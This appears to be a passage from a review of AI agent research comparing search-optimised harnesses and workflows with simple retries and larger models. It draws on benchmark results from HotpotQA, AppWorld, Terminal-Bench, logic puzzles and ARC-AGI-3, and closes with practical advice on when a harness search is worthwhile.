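On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B with an optimised harness beat Qwen3-32B overall when each had one attempt per question. On the hard questions, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts with its original harness, and 70.7% and 73.2% with two optimised ones, while Qwen3-32B solved 78.0%. These percentages fit a set of 41 questions, so Qwen3-32B's lead is only two or three questions. A repeat search that gave more weight to hard questions raised single-attempt accuracy on them from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with Qwen3-32B's 59.5%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

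Results were more favourable on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps. GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort covered 82.5% of the hard tasks with the original harness and between 88.9% and 92.1% with harnesses optimised by search. Raising the reasoning effort to high with the original harness also gave 92.1%, matching the best optimised harness.

Gains in reliability can also turn into losses on other datasets. When Kim and colleagues moved the optimised classification harness to three new datasets, its coverage at 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the original harness's. The optimised harness chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. For a set of banking queries that each have exactly one label, it chose a prompt that allows several, which suits criminal charges.

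### Revising the harness or trying again

Wang, Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between harness revision and plain retries. They gave every method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged the scores over three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
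| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One shared harness, revised over five rounds | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness for each task, revised over five rounds | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the model picked the one it judged best of the five independent attempts, while the other methods returned their last attempt. Both independent attempts and a separate harness for each task improved the scores of all three models. Revising the shared harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3 to 69.7, apparently because the model misjudged its own work.

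When tests were available, revising the solution beat revising the harness. The three-point gap between independent attempts and the shared harness amounts to fewer than three tasks per model, which is too small to show that harness revision does harm. But the budget counted only attempts at tasks, not the extra calls that analysed logs and rewrote the harness, so the comparison, if anything, gave harness revision an advantage.

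A good argument for search is that a better harness could help with every later task without extra attempts. Retries have to be run again on every new task, and the 87.1 result also requires tests for each one. But the argument depends on the gain carrying over to new tasks, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no gain on their held-out tasks. HarnessCompass's gain of 8.8 points on 450 unseen tasks gives the argument some support.

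### Which structures earn their cost?

If a search finds a useful workflow, its structure might also be useful elsewhere. Cadet and colleagues analysed 28,568 workflows from their AFlow searches on 26 kinds of logic puzzle. The searches used the small models GPT-5.4 mini and nano without tools, and could combine six structures. The table covers workflows that used only one structure.

| Structure | Average score (%) | Cost per 20 puzzles |
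|---|---|---|
| One agent working in steps | 9 | $0.05 |
| Independent workers, then one model combines their answers | 15 | $0.07 |
| Debate | 17 | $0.09 |
| Debate with a moderator | 19 | $0.12 |
| Workers directed by a coordinator | 15 | $0.21 |
| Workers taking turns to write in a shared document | 25 | $0.20 |

The shared document did best, solving about 1.6 more puzzles in 20 than debate for 11 cents more, or 7 cents per additional solution. The coordinator cost about three times as much as independent workers and brought no gain. Workflows that added a final single-agent step to independent workers, debate or a shared document cost more and scored lower than those without it. However, the search may have added such steps mainly on puzzles where simpler designs were failing.

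Comparing workflows on the same kind of puzzle removes part of this problem. Cadet and colleagues made this comparison for the 13 puzzles on which design features predicted the score, and checked the results on separate searches. In those searches, a shared document was associated with a median gain of 13.5 points, longer prompts with a gain of 11.8, and starting with independent workers with a loss of 4.5. The wording of the instructions therefore mattered about as much as the arrangement of the agents.

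These are correlations. A shared document also uses more computing, and the study did not compare it with a vote that used the same amount, so the extra tokens might explain part of its advantage. The result does suggest that independent attempts followed by a summary are a poor choice for puzzles that need careful tracking of constraints.

The larger GPT-5.4, answering once without a workflow, beat the average workflow on 17 of the 26 puzzles. It scored 58% on Sudoku, compared with 30% for the average workflow, but 10% on puzzles about following written directions, where the average workflow scored 56%. The average includes early and failed designs, so a finished search would do better, but the choice between a workflow and a larger model depends on the task.

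### What sampling cannot supply

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a result that helps to explain this pattern. Let Y be the right answer, X the text that every agent receives, and H everything the agents write to one another. If no agent has private evidence about Y and no tool supplies any, then

I(Y; H | X) = 0

which means that the discussion contains no information about the answer beyond what X already held. A discussion may still help a model to work out what X implies, but repeated attempts and longer reasoning can do that too.

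Tools remove the limit, because a different action can bring in new evidence. On the HotpotQA question about the producer of *Blow Out*, for example, none of the original harness's 128 attempts reached the right page, so a vote over their answers would have been useless. The optimised harness used a better search query and nearly always reached that page.

Unfamiliar games gave harness revision its largest advantage over continued play with a fixed harness. On ARC-AGI-3, Wang, Zhu and colleagues also separated the effect of keeping notes from that of writing tools:

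| ARC-AGI-3 score | Fixed harness | Revises its notes | Also revises tools and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The starting harness was already strong, so these gains go beyond rediscovering standard practice. On five longer games from EdgeBench, with 12 hours for each, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Terminal-Bench offers less room for such gains because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve.

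*A²Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast for a search that derives its own building blocks from worked examples. The search improved on earlier methods by an average of 2.4% on general benchmarks and 19.3% on tasks in simulated environments. However, the paper compares it with other methods, not with repeated attempts using the same amount of computing.

Before starting a search, it helps to run the existing agent many times on the tasks it fails. If it sometimes succeeds, voting among its answers, testing them or retrying may be enough. If it never succeeds but a larger model in the same harness does, the model is probably the limit. A search is most promising when the logs show that the agent lacked a fact or tool the task required.
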